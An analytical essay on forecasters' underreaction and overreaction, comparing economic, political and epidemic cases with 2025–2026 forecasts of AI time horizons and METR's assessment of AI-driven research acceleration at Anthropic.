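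Prediction market traders did not expect the jump either. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) gave a 22% chance that a model released by the end of August 2026 would reach a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate. By December, four months before Mythos Preview, they had lowered the probability to 15%. Some decline is sensible when months pass without a jump, and with at most 26 traders the change may mean very little.

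The same lull and reversal appear in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks the dates prominent forecasters have published. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 most moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Nordhaus, by contrast, found long runs of revisions in the same direction in economic forecasts. The agreement in early 2026 is weak evidence of underreaction, because everyone was reacting to the same new models.

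Forecasters have also had to revise their view of their own profession. In February 2026, the panel's superforecasters expected AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of the superforecasters thought the milestone would mean little, because the human scores date from 2024 and many questions reward access to data more than judgment. By July, AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true then but no longer is.

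### Halfway between two trends

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to the old one. Todd attributes many of his early misses to often forecasting halfway between the two trends. Progress stayed on the faster one.

METR's time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. Over the next year, the seven-month trend would multiply the horizon by 3.3 and the four-month trend by 8. Someone who thinks the two trends equally likely should forecast a rise of about five times. That forecast will be off by a factor of about 1.6 whichever trend holds, whereas a forecast based on the wrong trend would be off by a factor of 2.4.

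A forecast halfway between the slower and faster trends stops being sensible as evidence accumulates. The table is for a case where progress is on the faster trend, each measurement is typically off by about 40%, and the forecaster starts by giving the faster trend a 50% probability. Each result is calculated from the latest measurement alone, on the assumption that it falls exactly on the faster trend.

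| Months of new data | Old trend predicts | New trend predicts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of new trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.4 | 59% |
| 8 | 2.2 times | 4 times | 4.2 | 81% |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times | 26 | 96% |

After four months the two trends are still hard to tell apart, so a forecaster who has hardly moved from the middle has not made a mistake. A forecaster who is still in the middle after a year has underreacted. The evidence builds slowly at first and then quickly, because the gap between the trends keeps widening while the measurement error stays the same size.

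A forecaster could reasonably start out more sceptical, since most apparent breaks in a trend turn out to be noise. One who starts with a 10% probability of a new trend, instead of 50%, reaches 74% after the same year of data. That forecaster should lean towards the new trend but still allow for the old one.

Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. By his account, he was a little late at worst. The panel's median expert did worse, with a forecast in the spring of 2026 that still implied doubling every seven months. That was the old trend, and the faster one had already lasted two years.

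In January 2026, when the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate was 4 hours and 49 minutes, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She was unsure which of two trends held, so she chose a figure between them. Doubling every seven months would have given about 15 hours, and doubling every four months about 35. Traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* expected about 20. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, ahead of both trends, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. A single result that far above the trends could still have been noise, since METR had few tasks long enough to measure such horizons well. But Cotra was right to reconsider at once instead of waiting for December.

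### Why 2% to 4% is a big step

Todd's other mistake was to measure benchmark progress in percentage points, which makes a rise from 2% to 4% equal to one from 10% to 12%. He came to see the first rise as equal to one from 10% to 20%, since both double the score.

If a model scores 2%, the odds that it solves a randomly chosen question are 1 to 49. At 4% they are 1 to 24, about twice as high. Multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount to their logarithm, called the log-odds.

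| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiply by | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1:49 | 1:24 | 2.04 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 1:9 | 1:4 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 1:9 | 1:7.3 | 1.23 | 0.20 |

So Todd's comparison is nearly exact. A step of 0.71 in log-odds from 10% would reach 18.5%. Log-odds also work near the top of the scale, where scores can't keep doubling. The same step takes a model from 50% to 67%, and from 90% to 95%. Measured in percentages, steady progress in log-odds therefore looks slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the score approaches 100%.

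The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise in percentage points gives about 66% by September 2026, and extending it in log-odds gives about 87%. The actual score was 94%. In August 2025, Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and 97% only in 2030. By January 2026, Cotra was extrapolating from an index of many benchmarks and expected 80% to 85% by the end of the year, which was much closer to the actual score.

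Forecasters can easily make log-odds look good in hindsight, because the projection depends heavily on where the trend starts. Most of the rise before 2026 came in the single jump to o3. A forecaster who measured the trend from o3's 24% onwards would have projected only about 55% for September 2026, so forecasters who switch to log-odds still have to decide which trend is real.

Scores can also stall below 100%. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that SWE-bench Verified scores were rising steeply and would soon approach their ceiling. The median forecast was 88%, but the best model reached 80.9%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved only 87% of the problems.

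## Forecasts of AI takeoff revised during 2026

People who forecast an AI takeoff follow benchmark scores mainly for clues about when AI will speed up AI research. Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, each published several dated forecasts of that speedup in 2026 and explained each change. Their views changed most in November, after METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic.

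### From 24 hours to more than 100

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

Her forecast is higher than either recent trend implies. From 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 32 hours after ten months if it doubled every seven months, and about 68 if it doubled every four. To reach 100 hours, it would have to double every 3.3 months.

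The 12-hour estimate was also very rough. METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was barely above the previous record. Cotra did not take the number literally and gave more weight to the tasks themselves. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months.

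Cotra expected even faster growth because long projects can be broken into pieces. Several people can usefully share a month of work on a website, but not the fixing of one small bug. If AI agents can reliably finish 80-hour tasks, some could manage a larger project and assign the pieces to others, so the project's length would matter much less. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The argument is plausible, but it had little direct evidence in March. The forecast may also be hard to grade, since Cotra expected METR to struggle to create tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

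Cotra's forecasts of more extreme events barely moved. In January, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts, according to a summary of her post on Planned Obsolescence. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high. In March she thought it was about right, because research also needs judgement and creativity, and AI still seemed worse than people at both.

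In August, Cotra scored ten other predictions on Planned Obsolescence (2026). For each of five areas, such as mathematics and video, she had named one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of achieving by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. By 13 August, AI had clearly achieved two of the ten: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra thought it had probably made a passable simple computer game too, and had written a publishable mathematics paper at least "in spirit".

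She concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't establish that. Her probabilities implied that AI would reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of the year. If the daily chance of reaching each milestone stayed constant until AI reached it, AI should have reached between three and four by mid-August. It had actually reached between two and four. Her conclusion therefore depends on her having expected AI to reach most of the milestones late in the year.

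Cotra chose not to raise her probabilities of extreme events mechanically, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are unusually easy for AI. Her caution was a sensible response to weak evidence, but it meant her forecasts needed a large revision in November.

### The AI Futures Project changes direction

The AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates later by the time it released a new forecasting model on 31 December 2025. It moved them earlier three times in 2026. The first two updates mainly concerned the Automated Coder, the group's term for AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The table gives the dates by which two of the group's forecasters thought there was an even chance of an Automated Coder.

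| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| 16 August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. New models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons, and METR had improved its measurements. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5.

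Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if horizons double every four months. By this rough calculation, more than a third of his revision came from changing his mind about what the milestone requires, and the rest from faster progress towards it.

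*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes a programmer twice as fast, the extra speed is 1. Kokotajlo estimated that this extra speed doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would make programmers about 20 times as fast. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

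The result depends heavily on the starting figure. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 times. Starting from 4 would have brought the date forward by eight months. Kokotajlo used 2 instead, partly because a METR experiment had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought that result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

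By August the group thought AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Three months later, it calculated that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between those two estimates, METR evaluators worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

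According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval leaves out a lot of the uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than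 its competitors do. METR said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, and its team was not unanimous.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff had seen early signs that it soon might.

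Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It took no payment for the work beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work.

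The assessment also showed outsiders some of what Anthropic had believed a few months earlier. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up well short of double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

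### Why doubled progress implies much faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called METR's assessment of the previous day the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the redacted evidence. She mainly argued that AI can't double overall progress unless it makes researchers far more than twice as fast.

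AI improves partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find ways to get more from the same computing power, which is called software progress. Suppose each adds one unit of progress a month. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still adds only one, software progress must triple. If computing power contributes half as much as software, software progress must rise to 2.5 times its original rate. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 times as reasonable, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

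Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed doesn't double software progress. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, with software progress proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power for experiments, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double software progress and nine times as fast to triple it.

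Cotra's last step accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. After months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ones, so they need still more help to keep up the pace. This raises her estimate of the speed-up to about 10 times, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day.

The following table applies the same reasoning to other speed-ups, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The ranges assume that training compute contributes 50% to 100% as much as software progress.

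| AI multiplies overall progress by | Software progress must multiply by | Researchers must work faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 1.7 | 2.1–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 times |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 times |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 times |

The tenfold figure is therefore much less certain than the doubling it comes from. If the estimate of 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI has multiplied progress by about 1.3 and researchers need to be only two to three times as fast.

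Cotra notes that 10 is close to the speedup Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. The agreement is encouraging for Cotra's argument, but either number could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### How one report can move a forecast by years

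On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

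METR's assessment was the largest reason. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so the group estimated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model, which was the most aggressive version.

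A change of this size can be correct. Suppose a forecaster has two models of AI progress and gives 80% probability to the slow one, which predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2032, and 20% to the fast one, which predicts it in 2027. A large speed-up in 2026 has a 4% chance under the slow model and a 40% chance under the fast one, a likelihood ratio of 10. Observing it raises the odds on the fast model from 1:4 to 10:4, or from 20% to 71% probability. The forecaster's average date moves from 2031 to the middle of 2028, and the most likely date moves from 2032 to 2027, although neither model has changed.

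This treats the speed-up as established, but the forecaster has only a report of it. Suppose an investigation like METR's would report a large speed-up in 80% of cases where there was one, and would sometimes report one by mistake where there wasn't. The right update depends mostly on how often these mistaken reports occur.

| Chance of a mistaken report when there is no large speed-up | Likelihood ratio of the report | Probability of the fast model |
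|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 71% |
| 5% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 33% |

Mistaken reports matter so much because the forecaster already considered a large speed-up unlikely. Someone who overlooks this will revise the forecast too far, which is a form of system neglect. The redactions make METR's reliability hard to judge, so two readers who agreed on everything else could reasonably end up at 33% and 71%.

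Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasting model in much the same way. It simulates many possible futures, and they kept those in which AI was multiplying progress by about 1.7 in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the futures they had kept.

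The group was right not to adopt February 2027 as its own forecast. Even among Kokotajlo's simulated futures, fewer than one in 25 had a speed-up that large, so the result depends on combinations of assumptions he had thought unlikely. When a model assigns such a low probability to what actually happened, it may well have left something out. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

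They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some of these don't allow for AI speeding up research any further, so their dates may be too late. One relies on Anthropic staff's own reports of how much AI helps them, so its date may be too early.

### Were the updates overdue?

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he was surprised only that so many people were surprised. People at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. He argued that anyone who made a major update in November was probably right to do so but must have made a mistake earlier. Nine days later, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asked what people had expected METR to find and told them,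 "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago."

Forecasters shouldn't wait for a report to make a revision they already expect. Whether people should have expected this result depends on what they could have known.

The strongest early evidence was the April survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up. By the arithmetic behind Cotra's argument, researchers working four times as fast would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, close to what the AI Futures Project inferred in November. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a true fourfold speed-up as a reason to "radically shorten my timelines", but considers one very unlikely.

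There was good reason to doubt people's estimates of how much AI helped them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The review also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In a separate METR (2026) survey that month, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR gave reasons to suspect that even these estimates were too high.

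Evidence about code was more objective but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that if each line of code was as good as before, coding agents alone must be making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, though others at METR disagreed.

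Even someone who accepted Kwa's lower limit had little reason to expect METR's result. Doubling researchers' speed would multiply the overall rate of progress by only 1.2 to 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up in 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. If METR is right, Greenblatt's forecast was too low, but it was consistent with the public evidence on code.

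The evidence that forecasters underreacted is stronger for the last few weeks before the assessment. In late September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document implied that Anthropic's index had been rising about 1.7 times as fast as before, compared with METR's 1.9. Forecasters who still expected 1.3 in October had probably discounted the company's figures too heavily. Anthropic had a commercial interest in looking successful, but it could also expect such figures to increase pressure for regulation, so forecasters should have treated its statements as some evidence of a speed-up, with a likelihood ratio above 1.

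METR added evidence that was new to the public. Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at released models could have argued that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and was otherwise progressing at the old rate. That argument became much harder to defend once METR included unreleased models. Outsiders also had no independent estimate of how much of the acceleration came from AI, the estimate that mattered most for takeoff forecasts. Part of the delay therefore came from late data, and part from reasonable distrust of a company's statements about itself. Mowshowitz is right that some of the delay was underreaction, but "months ago" is too harsh for anyone without access to Anthropic's internal data.

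### Moving too far

Other forecasters revised their dates at about the same time. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause in development. His warning is hard to compare with the other forecasts because its wording could describe a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

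Most of the forecasters who revised in the same direction were responding to the same assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of revisions may suggest. They were also in contact with one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article before publication, and Greenblatt helped with its calculations. Someone who had already updated on METR's findings should have updated very little more on hearing that others had done the same.

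Mowshowitz worried that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures Project thought it more likely than not. He said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The two estimates are closer than the dispute makes them seem. If "likely" means 60% and "under 50%" means 40%, the odds differ by a factor of 2.25, which is less than the effect of moderate doubts about METR's reliability in the table above. Mowshowitz also pointed out that when growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the forecast date by a lot. Lifland and colleagues had published within five days of the assessment because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned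 that their modelling might contain errors.

A forecaster who made a large revision in November did not necessarily overreact, even if 2027 turns out to be uneventful. The clearest sign of overreaction would be treating the 1.7 figure as certain, since METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3.

### Did Anthropic just catch up?

Anthropic may have sped up for reasons other than AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a spring analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests two possibilities. Mythos may simply have been a larger model, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. Or Anthropic might optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. METR's findings count against the first explanation, because unreleased models continued the faster trend and training compute had not grown faster than before.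 The second explanation is harder to rule out.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR with a more serious objection. In 2024, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast across the industry. Most of the speedup came from OpenAI, which had started training models to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began rising about twice as fast. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may just have benefited from the new training method a year later.

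This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. And it weakens one step in Cotra's argument, that Anthropic needs more and more help from AI to sustain the faster pace because ideas get harder to find. OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 and kept rising at that rate, even though coding agents were not yet good enough to be the cause. Apparently a new training method can keep progress at double the earlier rate for a year or more.

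If late adoption of the method predicts the observed scores as well as AI assistance does, the scores alone have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two explanations. They would then be good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but almost no evidence of the cause. The case for AI as the main cause would depend on METR's interviews and the redacted evidence.

METR attributes much of the initial acceleration in late 2025 to causes other than AI, and considers AI the main cause only of the faster pace in October 2026. A new training method could therefore have started the acceleration, and AI could since have become its main cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding.

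The two explanations predict different results for 2027. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should keep rising at roughly the current rate, and OpenAI's progress should not speed up again. If AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should speed up further, and other companies with similarly capable models should speed up too.

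## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. A dash marks a cell that the evidence doesn't settle.

| Case | First strong public signal | Speed | When most forecasters accepted the change | Main error | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession of 2007–09 | Job losses in early 2008 | Output falling at an annual rate of 6.3% by late 2008 | March 2008 for a recession, early 2009 for its depth | Too optimistic | Regular, but late and heavily revised |
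| Egypt, 2011 | Mass protests on 25 January | Mubarak fell after 17 days | About 30 January | Too sure he would survive | Visible crowds, hidden opinions |
| Syria, 2011 | Protests in March | Assad lasted until December 2024 | – | Too sure he would fall soon | Poor |
| Kabul, 2021 | First provincial capital lost on 6 August | Nine days | – | Too slow | Public news of lost cities, leaked estimates without probabilities |
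| COVID-19 | Spread between people confirmed on 20 January 2020 | US cases quadrupled in a week in late March | Disease modellers by mid-March, others unclear | Too low | Daily, but most infections missing |
| Omicron | Late November 2021 | Most common US variant within about a month | Second half of December | Case forecasts too low, then too high | Good early growth rates |
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024 | One announcement | Within weeks | Too low, then too high, then too low | Scores published the same day |
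| Faster AI research | METR's report of 5 November 2026 | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before | – | – | Mostly confidential |

Forecasters who had a number to follow often accepted that something had changed well before they accepted how big the change would be. Economists did this in 2008, and so did forecasters with Omicron.

The same delay can matter a lot in one case and hardly at all in another. Five days was almost a third of the length of Egypt's uprising but would have made little difference to a recession forecast.

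### Four explanations for slow forecasts

Many forecasters were late to start updating because they held to the base rate. Specialists in Arab politics relied on decades of stability, the New York Fed compared the crisis with mild American recessions, and David Manheim remembered that most alarming outbreaks had turned out to be minor. In the spring of 2026, the median expert's forecast of AI time horizons still followed the old seven-month trend.

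But using base rates is usually a good habit. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how trained forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used. Only one principle, comparing the question with similar past cases, was associated with significantly better accuracy. In an earlier tournament that Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, simple extrapolations of past trends beat all the human experts.

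Attachment to the base rate can't explain why people moved too far from it when they expected Assad to fall within weeks. It also doesn't explain why officials' estimates still lagged behind the Taliban's advance in the last days before Kabul fell. By 10 August, the rate at which the Taliban was taking cities was a better guide than any history of earlier wars.

The consensus among economists moves slowly partly because it averages the forecasts of people who each hold different evidence, and averaging preserves their caution. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by "extremizing", or pushing the average closer to 0% or 100%. That works badly for early warnings. If the base rate is 1% and the average forecast has risen to 3%, squaring the odds lowers the forecast to 0.1%. If we instead square the factor by which the odds have risen from the base rate, the forecast rises to about 9%.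 The project had little reason to notice this problem because its tournament questions were chosen to have reasonable answers between 10% and 90%.

Averaging doesn't explain the superforecasters' mistake of 13 March 2020, when they gave a probability of 86% to the wrong range of COVID-19 cases. If that figure was a plain average, at least 72% of them must have given that range at least 50%. If it was extremized, they could have disagreed more than that. Averaging also can't explain why individuals such as Cotra and Kokotajlo had to make such large revisions in November 2026.

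Late or missing data best explains the calm of summer 2008, when official figures showed healthy growth that was later revised away. It also explains much of the confusion about how many people had COVID-19, and about 40% of the error in the median forecast of AI companies' 2025 revenue. It doesn't explain the 13 March forecast, which was about the official count, or the low forecasts of unemployment, a figure that statisticians hardly ever revise.

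The risks of speaking early explain some public statements, such as Clinton's about Egypt and Biden's about Afghanistan. They may also explain why economists leave their forecasts unchanged for months. They don't explain prediction markets well, because traders make money by being right before everyone else. Yet traders lowered their probability of a 16-hour AI time horizon four months before Claude Mythos Preview. In Syria, American and Israeli officials had a reason to predict Assad's fall too early.

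None of the four is a very good explanation for the final week in Kabul, the forecast of 13 March or the low Omicron forecasts. In all three cases, people had fairly recent figures on something that was growing fast, and projected too little further growth. That resembles the error Wagenaar and Sagaria found in the laboratory.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

In every case in the table except Syria, the change happened. People remember these cases because it did, and selecting cases this way makes alarmed forecasts look good. Someone who predicted disaster every month for 20 years would have given early warning of the financial crisis, the fall of Mubarak, the fall of Kabul and COVID-19.

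The West African Ebola epidemic is the best-known example of a disaster that turned out smaller than feared. By the end of August 2014, countries had reported fewer than 4,000 cases. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), published by CDC modellers that September, projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. The epidemic ended with a little over 28,000 recorded cases, including those in Guinea.

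The projection of 550,000 cases and the count of 28,000 both exclude unreported cases, so they are the fair figures to compare. By that comparison, the projection was about 20 times too high, not 50.

Meltzer and colleagues' projection also assumed no further intervention or changes in behaviour. They wrote that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" if countries carried out the planned response, and that limiting projections to about three months might be more appropriate. Over about two weeks, their model was only 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone.

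The long-range figure depended heavily on the growth rate. The model projected 8,000 reported cases by 30 September, and to reach 550,000 by 20 January, cases would have to double about every 18 days. If they doubled every 30 days, the total would be about 106,000.

Better detection may have made the epidemic seem to grow faster than it did. In the Liberian county that includes the capital, *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* estimates that official counts included 18% of cases by early July and 30% by mid-August, after new treatment units opened. An epidemic that appeared to double every 20 days over those six weeks would really have doubled about every 31. Both percentages are very uncertain, so better detection can only be a partial explanation.

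Other modellers made similar errors. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) found that 18 of 22 models that assumed no additional response overestimated cases. Since there was a response, this doesn't prove the models were wrong, but forecasts that included some way for growth to slow had errors about 90% smaller. Forecasting studies also appeared a median of 50 days after their latest data, long enough for an epidemic that doubles every 20 days to grow more than fivefold.

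The warnings may have prompted action that helped make them wrong. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of the projection. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. CDC modellers estimated that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases between 23 September and 31 October. If those cases had occurred and kept doubling every 20 days, they would have grown to about 150,000 by 20 January.

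That calculation assumes the epidemic would otherwise have kept growing at the same rate, which is doubtful. By October, Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014) saw some evidence of slower growth in Liberia, which they reported in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* notes that the spread slowed sooner than expected, while the vast majority of people could still catch the virus. People who see neighbours die may also change their behaviour without hearing about the CDC's forecast. Governments had announced some of their aid before the CDC published that forecast, although officials may have seen the estimates earlier.

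The CDC was right that the epidemic was dangerous and help was urgently needed. Its projection was a poor guide to the final number of cases, but the modellers had not offered it as one. People who repeated "a million cases" without the condition turned the projection into a false alarm.

### How often technologies jump

Counting past jumps gives forecasters a base rate that doesn't depend on a few famous crises. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 technological trends, including the power of explosives and the length of bridges, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

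AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which were equal to at least 100 years. Only 14 of the 39 were clear departures from a well-defined trend, and ten events caused all 14. One of those events was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which equaled about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such large, clear jump, but that figure covers long stretches of history. The share of new data points that were large jumps averaged 1.4%, which is a better starting estimate of the chance that the latest result in a trend is one.

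Even 1.4% is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those proved large and clear on closer inspection, the share would fall to 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

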